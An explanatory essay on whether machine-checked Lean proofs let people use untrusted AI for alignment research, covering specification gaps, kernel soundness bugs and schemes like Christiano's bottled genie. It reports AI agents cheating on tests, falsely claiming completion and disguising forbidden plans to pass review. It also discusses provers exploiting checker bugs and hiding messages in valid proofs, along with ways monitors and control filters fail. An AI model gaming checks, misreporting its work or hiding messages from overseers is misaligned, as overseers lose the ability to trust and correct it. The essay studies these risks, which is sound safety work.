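# Machine-checked proofs from untrusted AI as help with alignment research

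## Why alignment pessimists distrust AI research help, and what a checked proof offers

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that do what people want, including systems far more capable than those people. One plan is to have AI do much of the research, but nobody has shown that the AI doing the research is aligned either. Formal proofs seem to offer a way around this. A formal proof is written in a fixed logical language, and a computer program can check every step. The result of the check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, so even an untrusted AI could write it. People disagree about how much this would help, even when they agree that alignment is very hard.

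### The trust problem

Here, an alignment pessimist is someone who thinks that aligning superhuman AI is very hard and that current methods will probably fail. Many pessimists also reject the plan of having AI solve the problem, because an AI able to do so would have to understand alignment better than the people who have failed to solve it. If that AI is misaligned, it may gain from their failure and can offer them a flawed proposal. People who could not find a sound solution may well be unable to tell one from a subtly flawed one. Testing the proposal cannot safely reveal a flaw that appears only in a system powerful enough to do irreparable harm.

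Eliezer Yudkowsky put a strong version of this in "AGI Ruin" (2022), an essay on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with human or greater ability across most kinds of thinking.) He starts from what he calls a pivotal act, an action large enough to stop anyone else from later building a world-destroying AI. His usual example is burning all the GPUs, the chips on which AI runs, which he doesn't recommend and uses only to indicate how powerful such an act must be. If people cannot perform a pivotal act today, an AI that can must know something they don't, at least that a certain sequence of actions leads to the world they want. Without that knowledge, people cannot work out what the sequence will do. He concludes that no output of such an AI can be at once powerful enough to save the world, checkable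 by humans, and safe to use once they have checked it.

The essay supports this with two further points. First, an AI's outputs act through the real world, which people only partly understand. Yudkowsky compares this to showing an air conditioner's design to someone in the thirteenth century, who could study every part and still not see why the air comes out cold. Second, an AI that understands its own situation can choose its visible outputs to deceive people.

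But people can sometimes check an answer they could not have found. Nobody can factor a well-chosen 600-digit number with known methods on ordinary computers, but a laptop can check two proposed factors in a fraction of a second by multiplying them. The inference from "people could not have found this" to "people cannot check this" looks much stronger for the plans Yudkowsky has in mind, which act in the physical world, because checking them means predicting their consequences. His claim would fail if some output were as easy to check as a factorisation and mattered as much as a pivotal act, but he thinks no such output exists.

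AI research assistants can mislead people without intending to. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) assume that the assistants are not scheming and still expect them to produce safety assessments that are convincing and wrong. They separate crisp tasks, which have clear criteria of success, such as proving a mathematical result, from fuzzy tasks, which do not. They worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically mistaken, such as deciding how well an honesty test predicts what a more advanced AI will do. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. The assistants may also make mistakes unlike human ones, share the same mistakes because they share the same training, produce more work than anyone can read, and rely on arguments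 that people cannot follow.

In physics, experiments eventually expose wrong ideas, but in alignment the corresponding experiment may be the release of a misaligned AI. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29% of samples to have completed such a task. They grant that many errors of today's models are fairly easy to catch, but they are concerned about the errors of later models.

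### How researchers judge AI alignment work today

AI already does some alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten known faults in smaller language models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (caving in to a user's stated belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's training). For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the target model for about half an hour on one GPU, received a score and tried again.

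The score came from public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. For a benchmark *b*, the fraction of the safety gap that a method closes is

closed(*b*) = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

where the baseline is the untrained model's score and 1 is a perfect one. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks, so a method that left any one of them at its baseline scored zero overall. Chen and colleagues threw out methods that measurably damaged the model's general ability. They then tried the leading methods on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, on larger models, and under Petri, an auditing tool that simulates adversarial conversations. The gains on the unseen benchmark held for all ten faults, and under Petri for almost all.

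Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap across runs, while proposals from six experienced safety researchers closed an average of 20%. The full study included 28 researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Chen and colleagues decline to treat this as a direct comparison because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. They also ran a trial closer to the plan pessimists reject, in which a weaker model helps align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 72% for the released version after Anthropic's full alignment training.

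All of this is experimental evidence, not proof. Each check samples how a model behaves in some situations, and the checks work best against agents that are not trying hard to defeat them. A monitor that read the agents' records afterwards found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Some agents disguised a forbidden plan so that it would pass review. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not making a strong effort to avoid detection and that a more determined agent could tamper with the scoring itself. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Claude's attempts still tend to show in its written reasoning, but adds that this may not be true of future models.

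The study's claims also cover only faults that benchmarks or audits can measure. An earlier experiment shows how much results can depend on the measure. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Claude agents looked for ways to train a strong model under a weaker "teacher". On small models, they closed 97% of the gap between the teacher's performance and the best the strong model could do, while two human researchers closed 23%. The same method gave no statistically significant improvement on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers also caught one agent skipping the teacher altogether, because it had noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct. Anthropic warns that later models may produce an "alien science" whose ideas people find much harder to verify.

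A pessimist can accept every number here without changing his mind, because the assistant he worries about would do well on all of these tests.

### Formal proofs, and a program that sorts nothing

An ordinary mathematical proof is an argument in prose and symbols that relies on a trained reader to fill in gaps, while a formal proof has no gaps. People or AI systems can write formal statements and proofs as code in a proof assistant such as Lean, which checks that each step follows by the rules of logic. The kernel, the part of the software that accepts or rejects the steps, is small enough for people to audit, although it can still contain errors. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, used Lean on some of the output of AI agents that had worked for weeks without supervision. They say the appeal is that nobody has to trust the model's reasoning, only the checker.

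Such proofs can be about computer programs as well as numbers. Someone first has to write a specification, which *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) defines as a representation of the program's intended behaviour in a formal language, including the types of the inputs and outputs and the conditions that the program must satisfy. The proof then shows that the program satisfies those conditions, but it cannot show that the conditions capture what was intended.

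Suppose someone wants a program that sorts lists of numbers and asks an AI for the program together with a proof. She specifies that for every input the output list must be sorted. Written out, for an output list *out* of length *n*:

for all positions *i* and *j* with 1 ≤ *i* < *j* ≤ *n*, *out*[*i*] ≤ *out*[*j*].

The AI returns a program that ignores its input and always outputs the empty list. The proof is that an empty list has no two positions to compare, so it can't break the condition. This proof is valid, and a proof assistant is right to accept it, even though the program is useless.

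The fix is to require also that every number occurs exactly as often in the output as in the input. Requiring only that the two lists have the same length would allow a program to return a list of zeros. Requiring only that every number in one list appears somewhere in the other would allow 3, 1, 3 to come back as 1, 3. A program that provably meets both the ordering condition and the condition on how often each number occurs does sort. It may still do so by trying one rearrangement after another until it finds a sorted one, which could take longer than the age of the universe for a list of thirty numbers, because neither condition limits the running time.

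Incomplete specifications have let trivial programs pass in practice. Bursuc and colleagues tested language models on writing programs with proofs from formal specifications. One specification, for sorting a list and removing its duplicates, was incomplete, and a model satisfied it by returning the empty list. When the researchers inspected a sample of their translated specifications by hand, they found a handful with trivial solutions. Some came from faulty machine translation, and others from people who had failed to capture their own plain-language descriptions. The AI doesn't need a bad motive to produce such solutions, since a search for any accepted answer will tend to find the easy ones.

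The weak condition is also the easier one to prove. In *The AutoProof Verifier* (2015), a study of non-experts using a program-verification tool, student groups had to write sorting routines and prove them correct. Every group whose specifications didn't contradict themselves could prove that the output was a sorted list, but the groups had the most trouble proving that it was a rearrangement of the input. An AI rewarded for accepted proofs has a reason to prove only that the output is sorted if the specification requires nothing more.

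### The escape argument

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, want proof to carry most of the weight in controlling advanced AI. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, observe that no system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood, and that people can validate a proof whether or not the AI behind it is aligned. As premises, the escape from the trust problem runs:

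1. A checker's verdict on a proof does not depend on the motives of whoever or whatever wrote it.
2. Checking a proof is cheap, even where finding it was very hard.
3. So people can use proofs from an AI that they do not trust.

To support the second premise, they point to MetaMath, a proof system whose checker is only 300 lines of Python. The checker's running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof, while the number of candidate proofs a search might have to consider grows exponentially with length. They would therefore let AI write the program and the proof, but not the checker.

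The argument holds up well against the worries that Bowkis and colleagues raise, because most of them concern a human reader. An AI skilled at winning human approval gains no advantage when a program checks its proof by fixed rules. The program applies the same rules to strange reasoning as to familiar reasoning, and a proof too long for anyone to read just takes longer to check.

Engineers already build on this argument. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a design in which AI agents write all the code and proofs, and the system must remain sound even if an agent acts like an adversary rewarded for passing the check. A pass certifies the property relative to a frozen specification. A failure proves nothing about the work, because the checker may reject correct work. These rejections reduce coverage but never let a false claim through.

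The argument shows that people may believe the theorem, as the owner of the empty-list program may believe hers. For the theorem to help with alignment, people must also be able to state one whose truth would matter, and a result about a mathematical object must carry over to real machines and their surroundings. Pessimists from agent foundations, the mathematical study of what goal-directed reasoning is, can accept the whole escape argument and still reply that nobody knows which theorem to ask for. Proponents of guaranteed safe AI, a family of proposals for checking AI outputs against a safety specification, answer that narrower theorems are within reach and worth having. These proponents can be pessimistic about AI too. Tegmark and Omohundro take human extinction seriously as a possibility and call present alignment training inadequate.

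Relying on a requested proof involves five parts: the checker, the prover, the theorem, a model of the world and the specification. The checker must accept only valid proofs. The prover is the AI that searches for proofs. Users don't need to trust it to rely on the checker's verdict, though someone still has to build and run a very capable system. The prover is therefore outside what engineers call the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for an accepted proof to mean what its user thinks it means.

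The theorem connects the program, the specification and a model of the world. In the sorting case, it states that the program's output meets the specification for every input. The world model here is small, covering only how the programming language behaves and assuming that the hardware follows it. Even *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, which treats the agents as untrusted, excludes attacks on the hardware, the operating system and the build machine. A theorem that some plan will injure nobody would need a model of far more than a computer. It would also need a specification of injury, and any difference between that specification and what people meant by the word is a specification gap, the same kind of fault that let the empty list through. Tegmark and Omohundro would have humans write the specifications, with AI helping to make sure that nothing people want is left out.

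## What a proof checker certifies and what it leaves open

The kernel takes a formal statement and a proposed proof of it. For example, the statement might be "4 is even", where a whole number *n* is even if there is a whole number *k* such that *n* = 2*k*. The proof supplies *k* = 2 and shows that 4 = 2 × 2. The kernel looks up the definition, substitutes 2 for *k*, does the multiplication and confirms that the two sides are equal. It checks each step of a longer proof in the same way. If a step concludes B from A and "if A then B", the kernel confirms that the proof has already established both and that the two A's are identical. It accepts the proof if every step passes and rejects it otherwise.

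Hardly anyone writes proofs at this level of detail. Lean's users, human or AI, mostly write tactics, short commands that run programs to fill in the steps. Those programs can be large and full of bugs, but they have to produce a proof term, a complete record of the steps, which the kernel then checks. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, a set of course notes, summarizes this as "the tactic engine proposes; the kernel disposes". A bug in a tactic will usually leave the user without a proof, but it won't produce a false theorem.

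### What the user still has to trust

Someone who relies on an accepted proof also relies on the rest of the trusted base:

- the logic and its axioms (statements that the system accepts without proof), which must not contradict each other
- the kernel's code, which must apply that logic correctly
- the compiler that turned the code into a running program, and the machine that runs it
- the definitions in the statement, many of which come from libraries that other people wrote
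- the match between the statement the kernel checked and the one the user had in mind

If the axioms were contradictory, every statement would be provable, and a checked proof would be no evidence that its conclusion is true. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so confidence in the logic has to come from outside it.

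The harm from a bad definition is harder to notice. Suppose an imported file defines *n* as even if *n* = 1 × *k* for some *k*. Then "7 is even" has a valid proof, with *k* = 7, and the kernel correctly accepts it, but the user learns nothing about even numbers from it.

The compiler matters most when the theorem is about software. A commenter on *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* (2026) points out that people can write software in Lean itself, so that the proof is about the actual source code and not a separate model. The compiler can still have bugs, and so can the runtime, the supporting C++ code that a compiled Lean program uses. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* (2026) describes testing lean-zip, a compression program with machine-checked proofs, by feeding it malformed files. A 156-byte ZIP file triggered a memory error in Lean's runtime, and every version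 up to mid-April 2026 had the fault. The tests also found that lean-zip's archive parser used a size field from the file without validating it, so a crafted file could stall or crash the program. Neither bug made a proof wrong, because the proofs assumed that the runtime was correct and nobody had specified how the parser should treat that field.

### Why intelligence doesn't help to prove a falsehood

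Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that no system can prove a falsehood is easiest to defend as a claim about logic. If the axioms are true and the inference rules preserve truth, a false statement has no proof, so even a superintelligence can't find one.

Relying on whatever the checker accepts also requires that it accept nothing except proofs. An AI that cannot prove a falsehood might still find a string of symbols that a faulty checker wrongly accepts as a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro address this by keeping the checker tiny and running it on cheap, extremely reliable hardware. That makes the premise plausible, but it doesn't remove the trusted base. Their 300-line MetaMath checker needs a Python interpreter, which is far longer, and assumes ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. It also cannot check whether the definitions and the theorem are the right ones.

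Their other claim, that checking takes little computation, is relative to the length of the proof, and proofs made only of tiny steps can get very long. *A self-verifying theorem prover* (2009) addresses this with a series of checkers. The first, Level 1, accepts only the most primitive steps and is simple enough for people to convince themselves of its soundness by reading it. Each later level, up to Level 11, accepts larger steps, so proofs become shorter and can be quicker to check. Each new checker is proved sound, so users don't have to take the larger program on trust.

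Lean's kernel directly supports a richer logic, including elaborate ways of defining new kinds of data. This helps mathematicians, but it takes more code, which leaves more room for mistakes.

### False proofs that Lean accepted

In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two soundness bugs in the kernel within a week. A soundness bug lets the kernel accept a proof of a false statement. One such bug is enough to make every statement provable, just as contradictory axioms would.

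Patrick Hulin found one of these bugs with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the release notes for *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), an attacker could exploit it only by running a hostile program in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. The fix came out on 22 July.

Ramana Kumar's bug attracted much more attention. On 25 July he published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Lean accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker for Lean.

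Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains the failure in his *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. When one data definition is nested inside another, the kernel generates an auxiliary definition. That definition omitted some parameters, so the kernel never checked them, and the disproof contained an ill-formed expression there. Nanoda did check them, but an unrelated bug made the old version accept the expression. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on 28 July, and the developers pushed a fix an hour later. Nanoda's bug had been fixed the week before. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

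Further fixes followed in August. The notes for *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) list twelve changes to make the kernel sounder or more robust. Five of them, including the two from July, fix known soundness problems. Two of those problems, including Kumar's, could also let a false proof past comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for suspicious proofs, unless the user also ran another kernel.

A false proof can also get through without any fault in the kernel. The security company Trail of Bits demonstrated this in September with *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), in which Lean 4.33.1 shows its usual signs of success for a nonsensical proof. Lean lets a proof run a calculation in compiled code and trust the result, and the compiled code for cutting up strings was wrong. The company found the bug while testing a new code review method with GPT-5.6. It affected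 all stable versions up to 4.33.1 and was fixed in the first release candidate of 4.34.0.

These cases all came from people looking for bugs or demonstrating them, and none shows an AI getting a false theorem past researchers who wanted a true one. There is less evidence about AI provers that leave the checker alone and change the problem. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, warns that a language model may rewrite a problem into an easier one and prove that, without showing that the two are equivalent, but doesn't say how often this happens. Some claimed proofs never reach the kernel. Sweeney (2025), in *Alleged Collatz Conjecture proof*, asked Lean's users about a claimed proof of the conjecture, and Michael Rothgang replied that its description looked AI-generated and that the file wouldn't start in Lean's online editor.

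Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, used to say that he had never seen a soundness bug spoil a piece of work. In an old mailing-list discussion with Matthias Schmalz and others, he wrote that he had many times seen work spoilt by unrealistic models, incorrect axioms and proofs of irrelevant properties. After the Collatz affair he was careful not to gloat, noting in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, and that another may turn up tomorrow.

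His older remark is good evidence about people who want a real proof. They hit kernel bugs only by accident, and rarely, because such bugs tend to be where, as *Lean4Lean* (2024) observes, the developer never considered that anything could go wrong. A system trained to get proofs accepted searches those places too. If a false proof is easier to find than a true one, training will reward the false one, so the low rate of accidents is weak evidence about such a system.

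### Checking a proof from a hostile author

*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones. It groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones.

For honest work, the blue ticks in Lean's editor are enough. They mean that the kernel accepted the proof, given everything the file imports. They don't show whether an imported theorem contains "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. An axiom audit does show this, because it uses one command to list every axiom on which a theorem depends, directly or indirectly. Lean has three standard axioms, and any other entry means that a proof is incomplete, that somebody added an axiom, or that the proof trusts compiled code. The audit exposes the Fermat "proof" because that proof trusts compiled code. It can't expose a kernel bug, which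 a prover can exploit without adding an axiom, and it doesn't show whether the definition of "even" matches the word's usual meaning.

Another tool, lean4checker, replays the stored proofs through the kernel. This catches programs that add a theorem without having the kernel check it. But the replay uses the same kernel, so it doesn't catch mistakes made by the kernel itself.

The strictest option is comparator, which requires the user to write the theorem in a separate trusted file. Comparator builds the untrusted proof inside a sandbox, an isolated environment, because Lean code can run arbitrary programs while Lean processes it. It then exports the finished proof as plain data, replays it through the kernel outside the sandbox and confirms that it proves the theorem in the trusted file, so a proof of an easier theorem is rejected. Rute (2025) had argued on Lean's discussion forum for a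 checker that would be safe to use on AI-written proofs and in prize competitions, and wanted the developers to treat failures in it as urgently as kernel bugs.

Even with comparator, the user still relies on Lean's logic, the kernel, the sandbox, comparator's own code and the statement in the trusted file. Running several kernels reduces the reliance on any one of them. Lean (2026), a set of slides by Lean's developers, lists the main kernel in C++ and independent ones in Rust and Lean, and invites anyone to submit another to a public "arena", where disagreements between kernels expose bugs. The Collatz disproof shows both the value and the limit of using several kernels. It had to exploit two unrelated bugs, which is a lot harder than exploiting one. But lean4lean, the kernel written in Lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had ported that part of the code, so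 the two kernels were not fully independent.

The lean4lean project also aims to prove a kernel correct. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* (2026) reports that nested data definitions, the feature behind the Collatz bug, are among the last parts still to be formalised. The post, written by Max and Thomas, also announces a $256 bet between them. Max, who works on formal methods and security, bets that within a year an AI-generated proof will pass comparator, get the attention of at least two experienced Lean programmers and still take 48 hours or more to be exposed as flawed. Thomas, who writes Lean tools, bets that this won't happen. Max expects training on proof-writing to produce models that cheat, as training has in other areas, and doubts that reviewers will catch every trick.

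Both parties to the bet expect more soundness bugs, and expect AI to exploit them. Thomas thinks experts will catch the resulting false proofs quickly, because an exported proof is inert data that they can inspect in many ways, and a trick that survives one inspection tends to fail another. For example, the Collatz disproof produces an error when someone writes its malformed definition as ordinary source code. He worries more about a small trick buried in a huge proof, because a model can write 100 million lines.

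For research, exposing false theorems quickly is probably good enough, since one that survives for three days causes only some embarrassment. It isn't enough if a machine acts on each proof as soon as it is accepted, because nobody has time to catch an error first.

### What a valid proof can carry besides its truth

Even if the checker works perfectly and the proof is valid, the proof can carry a hidden message. A theorem usually has many valid proofs, which may differ in step order, naming or overall approach, and the prover chooses which one people see. A choice among *N* proofs can convey up to log₂ *N* bits to a reader who knows the code. With 1,024 valid proofs, that is 10 bits, enough to pick out one of 1,024 messages. Long proofs can carry far more, because each free choice between two alternatives adds another bit. The message might be meant to manipulate a human reader or to instruct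 another AI.

The simplest defence is to withhold the proof and release only the checker's verdict, "accepted" or "rejected". The verdict conveys at most one bit if it always comes at a fixed time. Otherwise, a prover that controls the timing can use it to send more information.

How much is lost by having only the checker's verdict depends on why people wanted the proof. The verdict is all they need if they want to know whether an existing program meets its specification, but a mathematician loses much more. Paul Christiano's 2010 post proposed a scheme for questioning a hostile AI, and commenters discussed what a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be good for. Several said its methods would matter more than the bare fact that the hypothesis is true. One cited Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which brought great progress on a deeper conjecture about modularity.

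A proof of existence raises a harder problem. The prover can prove that some program meets a specification by exhibiting one, and that program is what people wanted in the first place. They can't use it without releasing it, and a program of 1,000 bytes can carry up to 8,000 bits of information. The actual amount is the base-2 logarithm of the number of programs that would pass. This is smaller but may still be thousands of bits, because the proof constrains the program only where the specification does, and the prover chooses the rest.

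### Christiano's proposal for using an unfriendly AI

*What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (Christiano, 2010) is an attempt to get the witness out of an AI without letting the AI choose it. It imagines a brilliant genie that wants to destroy civilisation but cares even more about its own release. The genie sits in a bottle behind a filter. Its owner can destroy it or free it into another world, where it can't harm ours, and can always summon another genie.

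Letting any valid proof through the filter would be too dangerous, because a valid proof could still contain a threat or a trick. So the filter reports only whether the genie supplied a valid answer, and always after exactly ten minutes. The genie goes free if it succeeds and is destroyed if it fails.

The owner then recovers a proof from yes-or-no answers. She asks one genie for a proof of length 1, the next for a proof of length 2, and so on until one succeeds. Then she asks for a proof of that length beginning with 0. If the answer is no, she tries 1, and she extends the known beginning one bit at a time. She ends up with the alphabetically first of the shortest proofs the genies could find, so no genie chooses which proof she gets. A genie can't fake a yes, because the filter requires a valid proof, and a genie that fakes a no is destroyed.

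This takes about two questions per bit, so a proof of ten million bits needs around twenty million genies. Christiano also describes a much faster version. The owner finds the right length by binary search, then adds random conditions that about half of all candidate proofs each satisfy. If there are *N* proofs, *k* conditions leave about *N*/2*ᵏ* of them, and a second binary search finds the *k* that leaves only one or two. She can then let a whole proof through, because the genie has almost no choice left. For a proof of length one trillion, each search takes about log₂(10¹²) ≈ 40 questions, or 80 in all.

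The weakness is in the incentives, because the owner is safe only if each genie answers yes whenever it can. Each answer carries one bit, but twenty million answers can carry twenty million bits, so the narrow channel doesn't protect her by itself. Readers objected that the genies might coordinate without communicating, since minds in the same position can predict one another. Some could sacrifice themselves by hiding the short, harmless proofs, so that the search ends at a longer proof that serves them all. The fast version has the same problem, because if the genies hide most of the proofs, the owner adds too few conditions and leaves the last genie many proofs to choose from.

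Christiano replied that a genie which values its own release above everything else has nothing to gain from such a sacrifice. His critics doubted that anyone could build an AI with such a goal and keep the goal stable while the AI improved itself. An AI might also expect that a successor, once in control of the world, would reverse or compensate for its punishment. Christiano thought a suitable goal would be far easier to specify than friendliness, such as caring only about whether someone presses the AI's reward button before its punishment button. But he conceded that he couldn't prove how a rational agent would behave, and he later added a note to the post saying that the scheme doesn't work at all.

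Even a working version would have offered limited protection. Christiano notes that if most solutions are dangerous, a solution may be dangerous even when no genie has influenced it. In his example, almost every cure for cancer might also wipe out humanity.

### Requiring a unique answer

Nora Ammann, who works on guaranteed safe AI, suggested a more direct remedy in 2025: require the AI to prove that its answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, so its choice can convey at most one bit, however long the answer is. This limit doesn't depend on what the AI wants or whether it coordinates with copies of itself. The checker must not pass the proofs on, because the AI could hide a message in its choice of proof.

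For some questions this has almost no downside. A number has only one list of prime factors in ascending order, and a list has only one sorted version. But there are many correct sorting programs, because anyone can turn one into another by renaming a variable or adding an instruction that does nothing.

The obvious fix is to ask for the shortest correct program, and the first in alphabetical order if several are equally short. The AI then has to prove that every shorter or alphabetically earlier program is incorrect. When a reader suggested something similar for proofs in a comment on Christiano's post, Christiano replied that a hundred smart people might prove the Riemann hypothesis in a hundred years but very probably couldn't show that their proof was the shortest. In principle, a computer could settle that by checking every shorter string. For programs, there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000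 bytes alone, and no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program meets a specification. The shortest program may also be slow and unreadable. Requiring a unique answer therefore works much better for questions with a definite answer than for design tasks, which are most of what people would want from an AI researcher.

As a fallback, Ammann gives up uniqueness and instead puts an upper bound on the entropy of the AI's choice, which measures how much the choice can convey, in bits. With *M* acceptable answers, the entropy is at most log₂ *M*. If a specification provably admits at most 16 programs, the AI's choice among them can convey at most 4 bits, however long the programs are.

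Christiano's random conditions could help here too. With 1,024 valid answers, seven conditions that each rule out half would leave about eight, or 3 bits of choice. Ten conditions would leave one on average, but if each answer passes or fails independently, there is a 37% chance that none survives, leaving people with no answer. People also need to know roughly how many valid answers there are to begin with. An untrusted AI could understate the number so as to face fewer conditions, so somebody has to prove an upper bound on it.

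## The AI prover, its present ability and the dispute over its safety

In 2022, the best AI provers could solve fewer than half of a standard set of competition problems. By October 2026, OpenAI was publishing claimed proofs of conjectures that mathematicians had worked on for decades. People who accept the escape argument still disagree about whether building and running a very strong prover would itself be dangerous.

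### How a prover learns from the checker

A modern prover starts as a language model trained on a large amount of text and code, including existing Lean proofs. In further training, it receives a formal statement and tries to prove it. Some provers propose one tactic at a time, while others write a whole proof at once. Lean then runs the output.

Suppose the prover has to show that the sum of two even numbers is even. The numbers are 2*a* and 2*b*, so it needs a *k* with 2*a* + 2*b* = 2*k*. If it proposes *k* = *a* + *b*, Lean returns the remaining goal 2*a* + 2*b* = 2(*a* + *b*), and a tactic for algebra finishes the proof. If it proposes *k* = *ab*, the remaining goal is 2*a* + 2*b* = 2*ab*, which is false when *a* and *b* are both 1, so this attempt can't succeed. A prover that works step by step keeps many such partial proofs in a search tree and mostly extends the promising ones. Once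 the kernel accepts a finished proof, the trainers have a correct worked example that no person had to write.

They can use it in two ways. In expert iteration, they add the accepted proofs to the training data, train the model on them and let it try again. In reinforcement learning, they reward each attempt and adjust the model so that rewarded attempts become more likely. For a statement *s* and an attempted proof *p*, the reward is

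*R*(*s*, *p*) = 1 if the checker accepts *p* as a proof of *s*, and 0 otherwise.

Training increases the average of *R* over a collection of statements. *R* is a much more reliable reward than human approval, because a fluent but wrong proof gets no reward unless it exploits a fault in the checker.

Trainers learn less from Lean's rejection of a step than from its acceptance. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes using Lean's verdicts on single steps to train a model that checks ordinary written proofs. Many steps failed in Lean for reasons that had little to do with the mathematics, such as a rewrite in the wrong direction or an automatic tactic that was too weak. In a blind audit, the judge found that most of these steps were sound, as were 13 of 30 steps labelled as mathematical errors.

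Hard problems are also difficult to learn from, because the prover has no accepted proof to train on until an attempt succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. A thousand attempts give a 63% chance when *q* is one in a thousand, but only 0.1% when it is one in a million. A chess program avoids this problem by playing against itself, because its opponent is always about as strong as it is, but a theorem doesn't get easier for a weak prover. In 2022, OpenAI addressed this with a method it called statement curriculum learning. The researchers gave the model many statements of varying difficulty, without proofs. The model proved the easy ones, trained on those proofs and could then prove some of the harder ones.

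Somebody has to choose the statements, and the reward doesn't depend on how well they choose. A proof that 2 + 2 = 4 gets the same reward as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A statement mistranslated into Lean is as useful for training as a faithful translation, provided that the prover can prove or disprove it. Trainers could add a bonus for interesting theorems, perhaps those that later proofs reuse, but then they would have to decide what counts as interesting. So this kind of training can make a prover much better at proving or disproving formal statements without improving its ability to come up with statements worth proving.

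### From competition problems to open conjectures

OpenAI's 2022 prover solved textbook exercises, problems from American school contests and two problems adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for secondary-school students. On miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 formal statements drawn mostly from such contests, it raised the best score from 29.3% to 41.2%. In February 2025, ByteDance's BFS-Prover reached about 73%. *AI for Mathematics*, a digest of results, describes it as a fairly lightweight model that learned from Lean's feedback on its own attempts. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 reached 88.9% that April and ByteDance's Seed-Prover 99.6% in July. The scores aren't strictly comparable because the teams allowed different numbers of attempts per problem, but by July the benchmark could no longer distinguish between the best provers.

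Google DeepMind's AlphaProof had brought the method to wide attention in 2024. A language model translated about a million informal problems into Lean, and AlphaProof trained by trying to prove or disprove the resulting statements. People translated the six problems from that year's Olympiad by hand. AlphaProof solved three of them, including the hardest, and a companion system for geometry solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal, though AlphaProof took up to three days on some problems, while contestants had nine hours for all six.

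A year later, an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal level on Olympiad problems without Lean or any other tool, and wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, relays a note from OpenAI's Noam Brown that the company hadn't trained the model specifically for such problems. By then, general models were trained partly with methods already used for the provers. When van Doorn (2024), in *OpenAI "Learning to Reason with LLMs"*, pointed Lean's users to OpenAI's first reasoning model, Jason Rute replied that the approach closely resembled what worked in formal proving, which was a lot of search on each problem and self-improvement through reinforcement learning.

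Some early claims about AI's mathematical research were wrong. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found existing papers that the list's maintainer didn't know about. A Lean proof would not have exposed this mistake, because the kernel checks whether a proof is valid, not whether it is new.

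More substantial results came in 2026. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Luong and colleagues, 2026) presents a research paper that Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia generated. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues had language models write Lean proofs for open problems on a large scale, because they consider the models' informal arguments too unreliable. OpenAI ran into that unreliability in February, when it tried ten research-level problems set by experts. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), it concedes that correctness is hard to establish on such problems without expert review.

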